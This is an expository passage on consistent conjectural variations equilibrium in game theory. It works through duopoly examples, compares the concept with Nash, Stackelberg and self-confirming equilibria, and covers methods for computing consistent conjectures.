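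The Nash equilibrium fails this test. Firm 2 expects firm 1 to produce 6 units whatever firm 2 produces, so to be consistent, 6 would have to be firm 1's best output at every x2. When firm 1 produces 6 and expects no reply from firm 2, its marginal profit is 3 - 0.5x2, which is zero only when x2 is 6.

The duopoly's costs aren't jointly convex, so this example alone doesn't refute the claimed equivalence. A game that Chasnov and colleagues designed for a person and a computer program does. Both players' costs in it are bowl-shaped. If h is the person's action and m the machine's, the machine's cost is

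½m² + h² - hm,

and its best response is simply to copy the person, m = h. At the Nash equilibrium both actions are -0.2. With constant conjectures this point satisfies Calderone and colleagues' definition, but it fails their second condition, which would need -0.2 to be the machine's best action whatever the person did.

They clearly intend the stricter condition. In one of their numerical examples, the players start at the Nash equilibrium with constant conjectures, revise those conjectures to fit each other's replies, and end up at a CCVE that differs from the Nash equilibrium. Chasnov and colleagues' game also has a CCVE away from its Nash equilibrium, at actions of about 0.28 for the person and 0.37 for the machine. The consistent slopes there differ in sign as well as size. The machine moves 1.35 units in the same direction for each unit the person moves, while the person moves 0.54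 units in the opposite direction for each unit the machine moves.

Başar and Olsder's textbook appears to contain the same tension. According to Chasnov and colleagues, its Definition 4.9 requires both actions and policies to be consistent, where a policy is a player's rule for replying to the other. Constant policies at a Nash equilibrium meet the requirement for actions but not the one for policies, because a player who expects no reply would follow its best-response function, which generally isn't constant. Similarly, when both slopes are zero, the slope equations that Chasnov and colleagues take from Definition 4.10 hold only if neither player's best action depends on what the other does.

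Yet according to the same account, Proposition 4.5 states that a game's unique Nash equilibrium is also a CCVE, with the Nash actions as constant policies. The proposition probably concerns a weaker order of consistency. Başar and Olsder distinguish these orders by how closely a conjecture approximates the other player's reply. A constant is the crudest approximation because it matches the action but not necessarily the slope of the reply.

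The two concepts can also coincide for a different reason in dynamic games, where players act repeatedly as conditions change. In *Consistent Conjectures, Equilibria and Dynamic Games*, Jean-Marie and Tidball (2005) define "feedback-consistency" for such games and prove that the resulting equilibria are the Nash equilibria in feedback strategies. A feedback strategy is a rule for choosing each action from the current state of the game.

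From here on, a consistent conjecture is one that matches both the rival's action and the slope of the rival's reaction function at the equilibrium, as Bresnahan's condition requires. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a CCVE only if both reaction functions have zero slope there.

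## How does it differ from Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium?

In the two-firm example, Nash equilibrium, Stackelberg equilibrium and the CCVE all come from the same two reaction functions, but with different conjectured slopes. The slopes are zero for both firms in Nash equilibrium, -1/3 for the leader and zero for the follower in Stackelberg equilibrium, and -0.382 for both firms in the CCVE. Hollway similarly concludes that the theories of Cournot, Bowley and Stackelberg are related in this way, and that the "three theories are actually one".

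The shared algebra hides large differences in what the players know and when they act.

| | Nash equilibrium | Stackelberg equilibrium | CCVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player holds fixed when it considers a deviation | The other's action | Leader: the follower's best-response function. Follower: the leader's action | The conjecture, so the other's action moves |
| What each player believes | The other's action doesn't depend on its own | Leader: the follower will play its best response. Follower: the leader won't move again | The other would adjust its action at a definite rate |
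| Who moves first | Neither | The leader | Neither |
| What must be correct in equilibrium | Each player's prediction of the other's action | The leader's prediction of the follower's reply to any action | Each player's prediction of the other's action and of the slope of its reaction function |
| What information the story needs | A reason to expect the other's equilibrium action | The leader knows the follower's payoffs, and the follower sees the leader's action | Each player knows how the other would react, which depends on the other's payoffs and conjecture |
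| Outputs and profits in the example | 6 each, earning 27 each | 6.86 and 5.71, earning 27.4 and 24.5 | 6.63 each, earning 24.6 each |

The CCVE is not a Nash equilibrium because each firm could earn more by changing its output if the other's output stayed fixed. If firm 2 stayed at 6.63, firm 1 could cut its output to 5.79 and raise its profit from 24.6 to 25.1. It doesn't, because it expects firm 2 to respond by producing more, which would leave firm 1 with 24.2. The Nash equilibrium, where each firm produces 6, is not a CCVE either. A firm that expected its rival to cut output by 0.382 units for each unit it added would raise its own output to 7.02 and expect to earn 27.6.

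In this market, a firm gains from anticipating its rival's reply only if the rival doesn't do the same. A lone leader raises its own profit by 0.4 over the Nash level and lowers the follower's by 2.5. When both firms anticipate each other's replies, each earns 24.6, barely more than a follower earns.

In a Stackelberg game, the order of play makes both players' expectations correct, because the follower moves last and the leader cannot respond. A CCVE has no such order of play, so its consistency condition requires, by assumption, that each player's expectations match the other's behaviour.

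It also requires more knowledge. Models with several leaders commonly assume that the leaders know the follower's best response perfectly. In their work on conjectural Stackelberg games, Morri and colleagues object that leaders may know little or nothing about it, so they give the leaders conjectures instead. A Stackelberg equilibrium is then the special case in which the conjectures match the best responses. For a CCVE, each player needs to know the slope of the other's reaction function, but Morri and colleagues note in their paper on conjecture design that players usually can't access this derivative during the game. Knowing the other player's payoffs isn't enough to work it out, because the slope also depends on that player's conjecture. Firm 1 could know firm 2's costs exactly and still wrongly predict a slope of -1/3 if it overlooked firm 2's conjecture.

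### Two leaders at once

Taken literally, the phrase "double sided Stackelberg" describes that oversight. Calderone and colleagues use the phrase to give an intuition for conjectural equilibria in general, but add that the literal version, in which each player assumes the other is an ordinary follower, is only a special case. Under the literal version, both firms in the example conjecture a slope of -1/3 and produce about 6.55 units each.

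Both are wrong, because a firm that expects its rival to respond doesn't react as a follower would. Its reaction function here has a slope of -0.375.

Suppose the firms notice this and both conjecture -0.375. Their reaction functions then have a slope of about -0.381, and another revision gives -0.3818. The sequence starts at Nash equilibrium, where both conjectured slopes are zero. Double leadership comes one revision later, and at the CCVE a further revision changes nothing.

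In this market, a single revision comes close to the consistent-conjectures result (6.55 against 6.63). It does not when marginal costs are constant. If the two firms had no costs, for example, double leadership would leave the price at 2.4, while consistent conjectures would drive it to zero. The "double sided" description therefore conveys how the players reason, but it can be a poor guide to the outcome.

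If two firms both acted as Stackelberg leaders and produced 6.86 each, they would discover their mistake as soon as they saw the market price. Two firms producing 6.55 each would not discover theirs that way, because they are wrong only about the slope.

### When is a Stackelberg outcome itself consistent?

If firms can reach the Stackelberg outputs without anyone moving first, a further question is whether the conjectures that lead them there are correct. Julien, Musy and Saidi (2011), in *The Stackelberg equilibrium as a consistent conjectural equilibrium*, study an industry in which all firms choose at the same time. Some firms form conjectures, and the rest act as followers, taking all other outputs as given. Each conjecturing firm assumes one slope for the combined reply of the other conjecturing firms and another for the combined reply of the followers.

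They find that infinitely many pairs of slopes reproduce the outcome of a Stackelberg game with several leaders. A firm's output depends only on one combination of its two slopes, so the firm produces the same amount if it expects a stronger reply from one group and an offsetting weaker reply from the other.

Hardly any of these pairs satisfy the consistency condition. In a Stackelberg game with several leaders, each leader anticipates the followers' responses but takes the other leaders' outputs as given, as in Cournot's model. It therefore conjectures that the other leaders won't respond to a change in its output (a slope of zero), which is normally false. With two leaders, one follower, linear demand and constant marginal costs, each leader's reaction function implies that it cuts its output by half a unit when the other leader adds one. Julien and colleagues prove that the outcome can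 be fully consistent only in the limit of perfect competition, where the followers offset any change in the leaders' output and the price does not change.

The linear example also covers a single leader. That leader has no other leader's behavior to predict, and it correctly predicts the followers' reply, so the ordinary Stackelberg outcome meets the consistency condition.

The Stackelberg outcome still passes the test used by Julien and colleagues, because they require consistency only from firms that form conjectures, which exempts the follower. In the running example, firm 2 acts as if firm 1 would never reply. That is true if firm 1 has already committed itself. In a simultaneous game, however, firm 1's conjecture of -1/3 gives it a reaction function with a slope of -0.375, so firm 2's expectation is wrong. Bresnahan's condition applies to both firms, so under it the outputs of 6.86 and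 5.71 are a CVE but not a CCVE. The two tests differ on whether expecting no reply counts as a conjecture. It seems better to count it, because the follower's choice depends on that expectation as much as the leader's choice depends on its own.

### Setting prices instead of quantities

When the two firms choose quantities, consistent conjectures make them more competitive than in the Nash equilibrium. Output is higher, and the price and both firms' profits are lower. This result doesn't hold in every game.

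Take two firms that sell similar but not identical goods, have no costs and choose prices. Firm 1 sells 10 - 2p1 + p2 units, so it loses two sales for each unit it adds to its own price and gains one for each unit its rival adds. (These numbers are invented too.) Its profit is

u1 = p1(10 - 2p1 + p2).

If it expects a reply with slope r, its first-order condition is 10 - 4p1 + p2 + r·p1 = 0, and its reaction function is

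p1 = (10 + p2)/(4 - r).

The reaction function has a slope of 1/(4 - r), which is positive, because a firm whose rival becomes dearer can afford to charge more. Consistency requires r = 1/(4 - r), or

r² - 4r + 1 = 0.

The usable root is about 0.268, because at the other root, 3.73, a firm would expect its profit to grow without limit as it raised its price. When both firms have the same slope r, each charges 10/(3 - r).

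At the Nash equilibrium, the price is 3.33 and each firm earns 22.2. At the CCVE, the price is about 3.66 and each firm earns 23.2. A cartel maximizing joint profit would set a price of 5, and each firm would earn 25. The CCVE price is thus about a fifth of the way from the Nash price to the cartel price.

A Stackelberg leader in this market charges 3.57 and earns 22.3, while the follower charges 3.39 and earns 23.0. Both earn more than in the Nash equilibrium but less than in the CCVE. The follower earns more than the leader because it sees the leader's higher price and undercuts it.

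The result differs from the quantity-setting example because the consistent slope is positive here and negative there. A firm that sets prices charges more if it expects its rival to raise its price too, and the higher price also benefits the rival, whereas a firm that sets quantities produces more if it expects its rival to cut back, and the extra output harms the rival.

If the two firms in the price-setting market instead chose quantities and let prices adjust, firm 1's price would be 10 - (2x1 + x2)/3. The Nash equilibrium would then have a price of 4 and profits of 24. The consistent slope would be -0.268, each firm would produce 6.34 units, and the price would be 3.66, the same as when they set prices. So in this market the CCVE is the same whichever variable the firms choose, while the Nash equilibrium changes. The CCVE price lies between the two Nash prices.

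Light and Wang prove a related result for many sellers without requiring conjectures to be consistent. If each seller wants to raise its price when its rivals raise theirs (strategic complementarity), equilibrium prices increase with the conjectured slopes. Prices are above the Nash level when conjectures are positive and below it when they are negative.

The same reasoning partly explains "Olsder's paradox", a game that Geert Jan Olsder built so that both players would get higher payoffs at a consistent equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium. As Morri and colleagues present it, the payoffs have the form of a price-setting duopoly, where each player gains when the other raises its action and then wants to raise its own. At the consistent equilibrium, the players still earn less in total than they could by maximizing their joint payoff. Calderone and colleagues also solve a numerical game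 in which both players' costs are lower at the CCVE than at the Nash equilibrium, but they warn that this is not guaranteed. The quantity-setting duopoly is a simple counterexample.

### Does a conjecture handle strategic uncertainty?

Each conjecture specifies a single reply by the opponent, so a player who holds one may be wrong about the reply but does not consider other possible replies. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Calderone and colleagues that conjectures handle strategic uncertainty.

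In some games, a player can ignore uncertainty about the other player without lowering its average payoff. In the running example, firm 1's profit is linear in firm 2's output, so if firm 1 thought outputs of 4 and 8 equally likely and cared only about its average profit, it would choose as if it were certain of 6. Likewise, if firm 1 were uncertain about the slope, only the average slope would affect its choice.

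In other games, uncertainty about what the other player will do changes the choice. Suppose the two people in the earlier example draw on a common stock of 12 units. Someone who is sure that the other will take 4 also takes 4, and both taking 4 is the Nash equilibrium. Someone who thinks 2 and 6 are equally likely also expects 4 on average, but takes only about 3.55 because running the stock down to almost nothing would be very bad for them. Someone who was sure that the other would take 4.9 would make the same choice, but this person doesn't believe that the other will take 4.9.

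Consistency then rules out errors in the players' conjectures, at least near the equilibrium. If strategic uncertainty means not knowing what the other player will do, a CCVE allows less of it than a Nash equilibrium does.

The claim is easier to defend before the players reach equilibrium. In the same numerical game, the players revise their conjectures each round, and Calderone and colleagues note that each player's predictions of the other's actions are inaccurate until the process converges. But in every round, each player optimizes as if its current conjecture were correct.

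Hollway traces the oddity to Bowley's mathematics. Bowley wanted a firm's decision to reflect its subjective beliefs, and he represented those beliefs with a derivative. The standard treatment of subjective belief, which Bruno de Finetti set out in 1937, uses probabilities.

Rationalizability starts from players' uncertainty about one another's choices. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) assumes that each player assigns probabilities to the others' choices and does the best it can given them. He also assumes that this behavior is common knowledge, meaning that all the players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. An action is rationalizable if a player can defend it with a belief about the other, defend that belief with a belief the other might hold, and continue without ever reaching a choice that no belief could support. The players' beliefs about each other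 don't have to be correct.

In the running example this reasoning can be carried out by hand:

1. Firm 2 can't produce less than nothing, so firm 1's best response, 8 - x2/3, is never above 8. The same holds for firm 2.
2. If the rival produces at most 8, the best response is at least 5.33.
3. If the rival produces at least 5.33, the best response is at most 6.22.

Each further step narrows the range, and only the Nash output of 6 remains. The third step eliminates the CCVE output of 6.63 and the Stackelberg leader's 6.86. Bernheim's firms may be unsure of their rival's output, but they don't believe it depends on their own.

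With more firms, reasoning may never remove the doubt. Bernheim shows that in a market with linear demand and constant marginal costs, only the Nash outputs are rationalizable for two firms, while for three or more firms every output from zero up to a monopolist's is rationalizable. With the demand curve from the example and three firms without costs, a firm that expects both rivals to produce nothing will choose the monopoly output of 12. A firm that expects both rivals to produce 12 will produce nothing, since 24 units already bring the price to zero. Each of these outputs is a best response to expecting the other from both rivals, so three rational firms could all be badly wrong about the market. Neither a Nash equilibrium nor a CCVE allows for this, because both assume that firms predict correctly.

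### The other conjectural equilibrium

Game theorists also use "conjectural equilibrium" for a concept without conjectured slopes. Pierpaolo Battigalli analysed it in a 1987 thesis, taking up the economist Frank Hahn's idea that an economy is in equilibrium when nothing people observe makes them change their theories or plans. *Comportamento razionale ed equilibrio nei giochi e nelle situazioni sociali* (Battigalli, 2012), a commentary on the thesis, defines a conjecture as a set of probabilities for what the others will do. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its conjecture, and what the player then sees agrees with that conjecture.

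In one of Battigalli's examples, two players each choose between a safe action and a gamble. Player 1 always gets 2 from playing safe, and player 2 always gets 1. If only player 1 gambles, player 1 gets 3. If only player 2 gambles, player 2 gets 2. If both gamble, both get nothing. A player who plays safe doesn't learn what the other did.

Suppose both players play safe because each thinks the other will probably gamble. (A probability above one third is enough for player 1, and above one half for player 2.) Both are wrong, and either would get a higher payoff by gambling, so this isn't a Nash equilibrium. But neither discovers the mistake, because the safe action gives the same payoff whatever the other player does. The pair of safe actions is therefore a conjectural equilibrium, in which the players' mistaken beliefs persist indefinitely.

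Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, independently developed nearly the same concept and gave it the name that is now more common. In their model, players see how the game unfolds, so their beliefs must be correct about everything that happens in equilibrium but can be false about situations that never arise.

The equilibrium therefore depends on what the players can observe. Suppose the two firms in the running example choose their outputs simultaneously and then see each other's output. Each must be right about the other's output and plays its best response to it, so both produce 6. Battigalli proves more generally that in two-player games where both players see the whole course of play, every conjectural equilibrium leads to the same observed behaviour as some Nash equilibrium. In this literature, then, a conjectural equilibrium has the two firms producing 6 units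 each, while in the literature on conjectural variations they could produce 6.63 each or almost any other amount.

The two ideas are more alike when one player can respond to the other. In an entry game that Battigalli also discusses, a firm stays out of a market because it thinks the incumbent would fight. The incumbent would give way, but the firm never enters and so never learns that it is wrong. The cartel outcome with conjectured slopes of 1 survives for a similar reason. Each firm is right about the other's output but wrong about how the other would respond if it changed its own, which it never does. Bresnahan's condition rules out such mistakes for small moves, while a self-confirming equilibrium allows them because it only requires a player's beliefs to fit what the player has seen.

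The self-confirming concept therefore accounts for strategic uncertainty, which the CCVE does not. Battigalli (2015) argues that uncertainty remains pervasive even when people have played a game many times, made many observations and settled into a steady pattern. They choose well given probabilities that their experience confirms, but they still don't know everything relevant to their choice.

Such a concept can admit far-fetched beliefs, since a player may explain what it sees by supposing that the others behave foolishly. Rubinstein and Wolinsky, in *Rationalizable Conjectural Equilibrium*, limit these beliefs by combining the concept with rationalizability. Each player sees an imperfect signal of what the others did, and its beliefs must fit both that signal and the assumption that the others choose rationally given their own signals. The two safe players also meet this stricter requirement.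 Player 1 can suppose that player 2 gambles because it correctly expects player 1 to play safe, and player 2 can suppose the same of player 1. Esponda (2013), in *Rationalizable conjectural equilibrium*, adds uncertainty about the environment and uses the combined concept to check whether Nash predictions still hold when players know less than Nash equilibrium normally assumes.

Researchers on multi-agent systems have used the name in another way, which lies between the two literatures. Wellman and Hu, in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, require only that every agent's expectations come true and that each agent responds optimally to them. They simulated an exchange economy in which one agent modeled the others' responses. The economy reliably settled into a conjectural equilibrium, but which one depended heavily on that agent's initial belief, because its own actions tended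 to make its expectations come true. With some initial beliefs, the agent ended up worse off than if it had not modeled the others.

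## Does a consistent equilibrium exist, is it unique, and how is it computed?

For the two identical firms in the running example, finding the consistent slope required solving one quadratic equation and discarding one of its roots. When the players differ, or each chooses several things at once, there are more equations, which can have many solutions or none. Calderone and colleagues give a general method for quadratic games, where each player's cost contains nothing more complicated than squares and products of the actions. They consider only affine conjectures, which are straight lines with a slope and a level. A player with an affine conjecture in a quadratic game has an affine reaction function, so such conjectures can match the actual replies exactly.

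### The equations for the slopes

When each player chooses a single number, player 1's cost is

f1 = ½A1x1² + B1x1x2 + ½D1x2² + a1x1 + b1x2.

A1 is positive and sets how fast player 1's marginal cost rises with its own action. B1 is the effect of player 2's action on that marginal cost, and D1 is the curvature of player 1's cost in player 2's action alone. Player 2 has its own five coefficients. With cost defined as negative profit, both firms in the running example have A = 1.5, B = 0.5, D = 0, a = -12 and b = 0.

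In these terms, the consistency condition derived earlier is a pair of equations:

r2 = -(B1 + D1r1)/(A1 + B1r1),

r1 = -(B2 + D2r2)/(A2 + B2r2).

Neither equation contains the levels of the lines, so one can solve for the slopes first. The level of player 1's reaction function is then -(a1 + b1r1)/(A1 + B1r1). In the running example, this level is 12/(1.5 - 0.191), or 9.17.

Now suppose firm 1 runs two plants and firm 2 runs three. Firm 1 needs a conjecture about how each of three outputs would respond to each of its own two, which makes six slopes, and firm 2 needs six as well. Each set of slopes forms a matrix, R1 for player 1 and R2 for player 2. The coefficients A, B and D become matrices too, and the first condition becomes

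R2ᵀ(A1 + B1ᵀR1) + B1 + D1R1 = 0,

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The second condition again swaps the players. Mathematicians call equations like these, which are quadratic in unknown matrices, Riccati equations, and engineers know them from the design of automatic controls. The two are coupled because each contains both R1 and R2.

A solution gives a CCVE if it also passes a second-order test, which checks that each player has minimized its expected cost rather than maximized it. When each player's action is a single number, the test requires A + 2Br + Dr² to be positive for each player. For the two firms, this expression equals 1.5 + r, so r must be greater than -1.5, the limit given earlier.

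### Revising the conjectures

One way to look for a solution is to have the players correct their conjectures in rounds. In each round, each player works out how the other would react, given the conjecture the other currently holds, and adopts that reaction as its own new conjecture. (Chasnov and colleagues used a similar procedure in experiments with people.)

In the running example, if two identical firms start from the same slope r, each revision replaces r with -1/(3 + r). Starting from zero gives the sequence already seen, -1/3, -3/8, -8/21 and so on, which converges to about -0.382. Other starting points lead to the same limit.

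| Starting slope | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.25 | -0.364 | -0.379 | -0.382 |
| 0 | -0.333 | -0.375 | -0.381 | -0.382 |
| -1 | -0.5 | -0.4 | -0.385 | -0.382 |
| -2.6 | -2.5 | -2 | -1 | -0.5 |
| -2.7 | -3.333 | 3 | -0.167 | -0.353 |

The last two rows start on either side of the other root, -2.618. Slopes that low can't support an equilibrium, but the formula still applies. Each revision multiplies the distance from the root by about 6.9 near -2.618 and divides it by the same factor near -0.382. The root at -0.382 is therefore stable, meaning that revisions starting nearby converge to it, and -2.618 is unstable.

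The firms need not be alike. Suppose firm 2's cost rises to the square of its output, so that its marginal cost increases four times as fast as firm 1's. The equations become r1 = -1/(6 + r2) and r2 = -1/(3 + r1), and the usable solution is r1 = -0.177 and r2 = -0.354. Firm 1 expects little response from its high-cost rival, while firm 2 expects a response twice as large from firm 1. Firm 1 produces 7.46 units and firm 2 produces 2.93, compared with 7.06 and 2.82 at the Nash equilibrium.

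*Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Kalai and Stanford Model with a Cost Function* (Koreeda, 1992) solves the general case of this type of duopoly, with linear demand and a different quadratic cost for each firm. There are always two pairs of roots. Only one pair keeps the price above marginal cost, and both of its slopes lie between -1 and 0. A firm's first-order condition makes price minus marginal cost proportional to 1 + r, so a slope below -1 would mean selling the last unit at a loss. Koreeda credits the uniqueness result to Bresnahan's 1981 paper.

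### Finding the solution from eigenvectors

The revisions also point to a way of computing the answer directly. After two rounds, firm 1's conjecture has passed through firm 2's reaction and back again, and the combined effect is to replace r with

(3 + r)/(-8 - 3r).

This ratio of two linear expressions is a Möbius transformation, so one can compute it with a matrix. Multiplying the pair (1, r), where r is the conjecture, by the matrix with rows (-8, -3) and (3, 1) gives (-8 - 3r, 3 + r). The new conjecture is the second entry divided by the first. Only the ratio of the entries matters, so one can repeat the multiplication and divide only at the end. Starting from a slope of zero, the pair (1, 0) becomes (-8, 3), then (55, -21), then (-377, 144), with ratios of -0.375, -0.3818 and -0.38196.

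An eigenvector of a matrix is a pair that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Rescaling doesn't change the pair's ratio, so each eigenvector gives a conjecture that revision doesn't change. For this matrix, the eigenvalues solve λ² + 7λ + 1 = 0 and are about -6.85 and -0.15. Their eigenvectors are about (1, -0.382) and (1, -2.618), respectively, and the ratios in these pairs are the two roots of the quadratic for the conjecture.

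The eigenvectors and their eigenvalues also determine which root is stable. Any starting pair is a combination of the two eigenvectors. Each multiplication enlarges the first part 6.85 times and shrinks the second to 0.15 of its size, so after a few rounds almost only the first part remains. The exception is a start at exactly -2.618, which contains none of the first eigenvector. Every two revisions, the error shrinks to about 2 per cent of its previous size, which is the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger.

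Calderone and colleagues prove that the same holds when players choose more than one number. If player 1 chooses d1 numbers and player 2 chooses d2, the matrix has d1 + d2 eigenvalues, and selecting d1 of the eigenvectors gives a candidate for player 1's conjecture. The selected eigenvectors form the columns of a second matrix, with Y as its top d1 rows and X as the rest. If Y has an inverse, the matrix of slopes is XY⁻¹. When each player chooses a single number, the slope is the eigenvector's second entry divided by its first.

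For two actions against three there are ten possible selections of eigenvalues, and for 50 against 60 there are more than 10³¹. Near a candidate solution, revision multiplies errors by the ratios of unselected to selected eigenvalues. These ratios are all below one in magnitude only if the selected eigenvalues are the largest in magnitude. When there is a clear gap between the d1 largest and the rest, exactly one selection is stable, and the computation does not need to try the others.

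The paper's numerical examples section gives the opposite instruction, to select the eigenvalues of smallest magnitude. In the running example this would pick -2.618, so the theorem, not the instruction, is correct for the matrix as the paper defines it. The error may come from a proof that uses the inverse of the matrix. The inverse has the same eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues are the reciprocals of the original ones, so the largest become the smallest, and selecting the smallest would be correct.

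### The simulated games

In the first of the paper's two simulations, one player has two actions and the other has three. Each player's marginal cost rises by 1 per unit of its own action, and the randomly drawn interaction coefficients lie between -0.5 and 0.3. The D matrices are slightly negative. This is the game mentioned earlier, in which both players start at the Nash equilibrium and end at a CCVE with lower costs.

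The players' predictions are wrong during their 20 revisions because each player fits its conjecture to the other's reaction function while the other is still revising that function.

Removing the interaction terms from this game also provides a check on which eigenvalues to select. The matrix then has two eigenvalues of -10 and three of -0.2. Players who don't affect each other's choices should conjecture slopes of zero, and that conjecture corresponds to the two eigenvalues of -10, which are the largest in magnitude.

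In the second simulation, one player's action has 50 components and the other's has 60, with interaction coefficients drawn at random between -1 and 1. Calderone and colleagues generated five such games, and the revisions converged in all of them, with the distance from the equilibrium falling exponentially. Games of this size arise when players act over time. If each player commits in advance to a 50-step plan, and costs are quadratic and the system is linear, the whole plan counts as one action with 50 or more components.

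The five games show that the computation is practical on a large scale, but they favour convergence. Each player's marginal cost rises by 13 per unit of its own action. By a standard estimate for random matrices, the strongest combined effect of the other player's actions in a game like this is about 8.5. Each player's own action therefore affects its marginal cost more than the other player's actions do, so the five successes provide little evidence of how often the method fails when interactions are stronger.

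### Games without a consistent equilibrium

For two identical players with one action each, the consistency equations reduce to

Br² + (A + D)r + B = 0,

which has real roots only if A + D is at least twice as large as B, ignoring signs. In a duopoly with linear demand, D is zero, B is the rate at which the price falls with output, and A is twice that rate plus the rate at which marginal cost rises. The condition therefore holds if marginal cost is constant or rising. It fails if marginal cost falls as output grows.

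Suppose each firm in the running example has a cost of 7x - x²/8, so that its marginal cost starts at 7 and falls by 0.25 for each unit it produces. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm produces 4 units at a price of 8 and earns 6. Each firm's best response falls by two thirds of a unit for each unit its rival adds. But no consistent slope exists, because it would have to satisfy r² + 1.5r + 1 = 0, which has no real solution.

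Repeatedly revising the conjectures from zero gives -0.67, -1.2, -3.33, 0.55, -0.49, -0.99, -1.96 and 2.19, and the sequence never settles. If the firms followed this procedure literally, it would break down at -1.2, where a firm expects its rival to cut output by more than the firm itself adds. With falling marginal costs, the firm then has no best output. Calderone and colleagues describe this case in terms of eigenvalues. When selecting the largest eigenvalues splits a complex conjugate pair, the only conjectures that are even marginally stable are complex numbers, which cannot describe anyone's expectations. Real conjectures oscillate. In games with several actions, other selections may still give real solutions, but those are unstable.

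Constant marginal cost is the borderline case. For two firms without costs, each revision replaces r with -1/(2 + r), so starting from zero the slopes are -1/2, -2/3, -3/4, -4/5 and so on. They approach the consistent slope of -1 slowly, reaching only -0.990 after 100 revisions, because the two eigenvalues are equal and neither dominates. If the starting slope is slightly below -1, the slopes first move away from -1, take values far from it, and then approach it from above.

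### Stable solutions that are not equilibria, and equilibria that are not stable

Convergence alone does not guarantee an equilibrium, since the revisions use only the first-order conditions. Consider an invented game in which player 1's cost is

½x1² + x1x2 - 2x2²,

plus terms that don't affect the slopes, and player 2's cost has the same form. Each player benefits when the other takes an extreme action in either direction. The consistent slopes solve r² - 3r + 1 = 0, so they are 0.382 and 2.618. From a slope of 0.5, the revisions run 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.33, 2.5 and on to 2.618.

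The procedure settles on a slope of 2.618, which does not give an equilibrium. The second-order test gives about -21 for this slope, so a player with this conjecture expects its cost to fall without limit as its own action becomes more extreme. The slope of 0.382 passes the test, with a value of about 1.2, and gives a CCVE, but revisions starting near it lead away, so someone who ran the procedure until the numbers settled would miss it.

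Calderone and colleagues therefore recommend finding the stable solution first, then testing it. They note that the solution always passes if each player's cost is bowl-shaped in both players' actions together, though this condition is far stricter than necessary. The running example doesn't meet it, because D is zero, yet its CCVE passes with a value of 1.12.

Bowl-shaped costs bring a different complication. Since every real solution then passes the test, a game can have more than one CCVE. Take another invented game, where player 1's cost is

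x1² + x1x2 + ½x2² - 10x1,

player 2's is the same with the roles swapped, and actions can be negative. The consistent slopes are again -0.382 and -2.618, but this time both belong to equilibria. In one, both players choose 4.47 and have a cost of about 5.3. In the other, both choose -4.47 and have a cost of about 94.7. Each player is doing the best it can given its conjecture, and each conjecture is right about the other's reaction function.

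If the players start with conjectures of zero and revise them, they reach the first equilibrium. Calderone and colleagues use "unique stable equilibrium" to mean the only one that players could reach by revising. This is a reasonable way to choose between the two equilibria if players do revise their conjectures this way. Otherwise, consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### When straight lines are not enough

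When reaction functions are curved, whether a consistent equilibrium exists depends on how much of the reaction function the conjecture must match. Morri and colleagues report that duopolies with quadratic marginal cost may have no consistent polynomial conjectures and no symmetric consistent conjectures that are analytic (expressible as power series). Existence proofs generally require special settings, such as particular Cournot duopolies, voluntary contributions to a public good or models of electricity markets.

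The earlier example of two firms with costs of x³/24 shows how this happens. Their marginal cost is x²/8, and straight-line conjectures with a slope of -0.216 match the action and slope at the equilibrium. To match the whole reaction function, both firms would need a function R for which x = R(y) satisfies

12 - x - 0.5y - 0.5xR′(x) - x²/8 = 0

whatever the rival's output y. If R is a straight line, nothing in the equation offsets the x² from marginal cost. A quadratic R can offset it, if its leading coefficient is -1/8, but the terms that are left then make x a straight-line function of y, which contradicts the assumption that R is quadratic. Polynomials of higher degree introduce higher powers that nothing cancels. So this market has a CCVE if conjectures have to match the action and slope only at the equilibrium point itself. Bresnahan's full definition of 1981 is stricter, because it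 requires the slopes to match throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and no polynomial does that here.

Allowing more general conjectures can also produce too many equilibria. Klemperer and Meyer's *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* shows that every outcome is an equilibrium under Bresnahan's generalised definition of 1983. The paper treats a firm's reaction function as its strategy and interprets consistent conjectures as a dominant strategy equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy is best whatever the other does.

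In the running example, "whatever the other does" can refer to shifts in the level of the rival's line. Suppose firm 2's line moves up by one unit, to 10.17 - 0.382x1. Firm 1's best point on the new line is where it produces 6.19 and firm 2 produces 7.80. That point also lies on firm 1's own reaction function, 9.17 - 0.382x2. The same is true for any other parallel shift, so firm 1 could commit to its line in advance and still end up at its best point.

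Lines that are best against only one position of the rival's line are much easier to find. If firm 2 follows x2 = 1 + 0.8x1, firm 1's best point on that line is where both firms produce 5. The same is true for firm 2 if firm 1 follows x1 = 1 + 0.8x2. Each line is a best reply to the other, and similar pairs of lines support many other outcomes. But if firm 2's line moves up by one unit, firm 1's best output is 4.78, while it produces 7.22 if it follows its own line.

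### How uncertain demand restores a single answer

Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, studied the same problem in a form closer to business practice. Each firm chooses a supply function, a schedule of how much it will sell at each price. When the firms know demand exactly, there is an "enormous multiplicity" of equilibria, because only one point on each schedule is used and the slope elsewhere is unrestricted.

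In the running example, upward-sloping schedules can support any equal outputs from the Nash level of 6 up to, but not including, the competitive level of 8. For example, both firms produce 7 if each offers 7 units at a price of 5 and 2.67 more for each unit increase in price. If firm 1 increased its output, the price would fall, and firm 2 would cut 0.57 units for each unit firm 1 added. Because the schedules are identical, each firm's response has the slope of -0.57 that the other must conjecture for both to produce 7.

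Uncertain demand puts the rest of the schedule to use. If demand turns out stronger than expected and the price rises to 6, the schedule above commits the firm to 9.67 units, when 8.4 would be best at that price. To be optimal at every price that might occur, a schedule S(p) in the running example must satisfy

S′(p) = S/(p - 0.5S) - 2.

One solution is the straight line S = 1.236p. If a schedule starts above this line, it becomes steeper until marginal cost reaches the price. If it starts below, it eventually bends backwards, so the firm offers less at higher prices. If demand shocks can be of any size, neither kind of schedule works at every price, so the straight line is the only equilibrium. With normal demand, each firm produces 6.63 at a price of 5.37, the same as in the CCVE.

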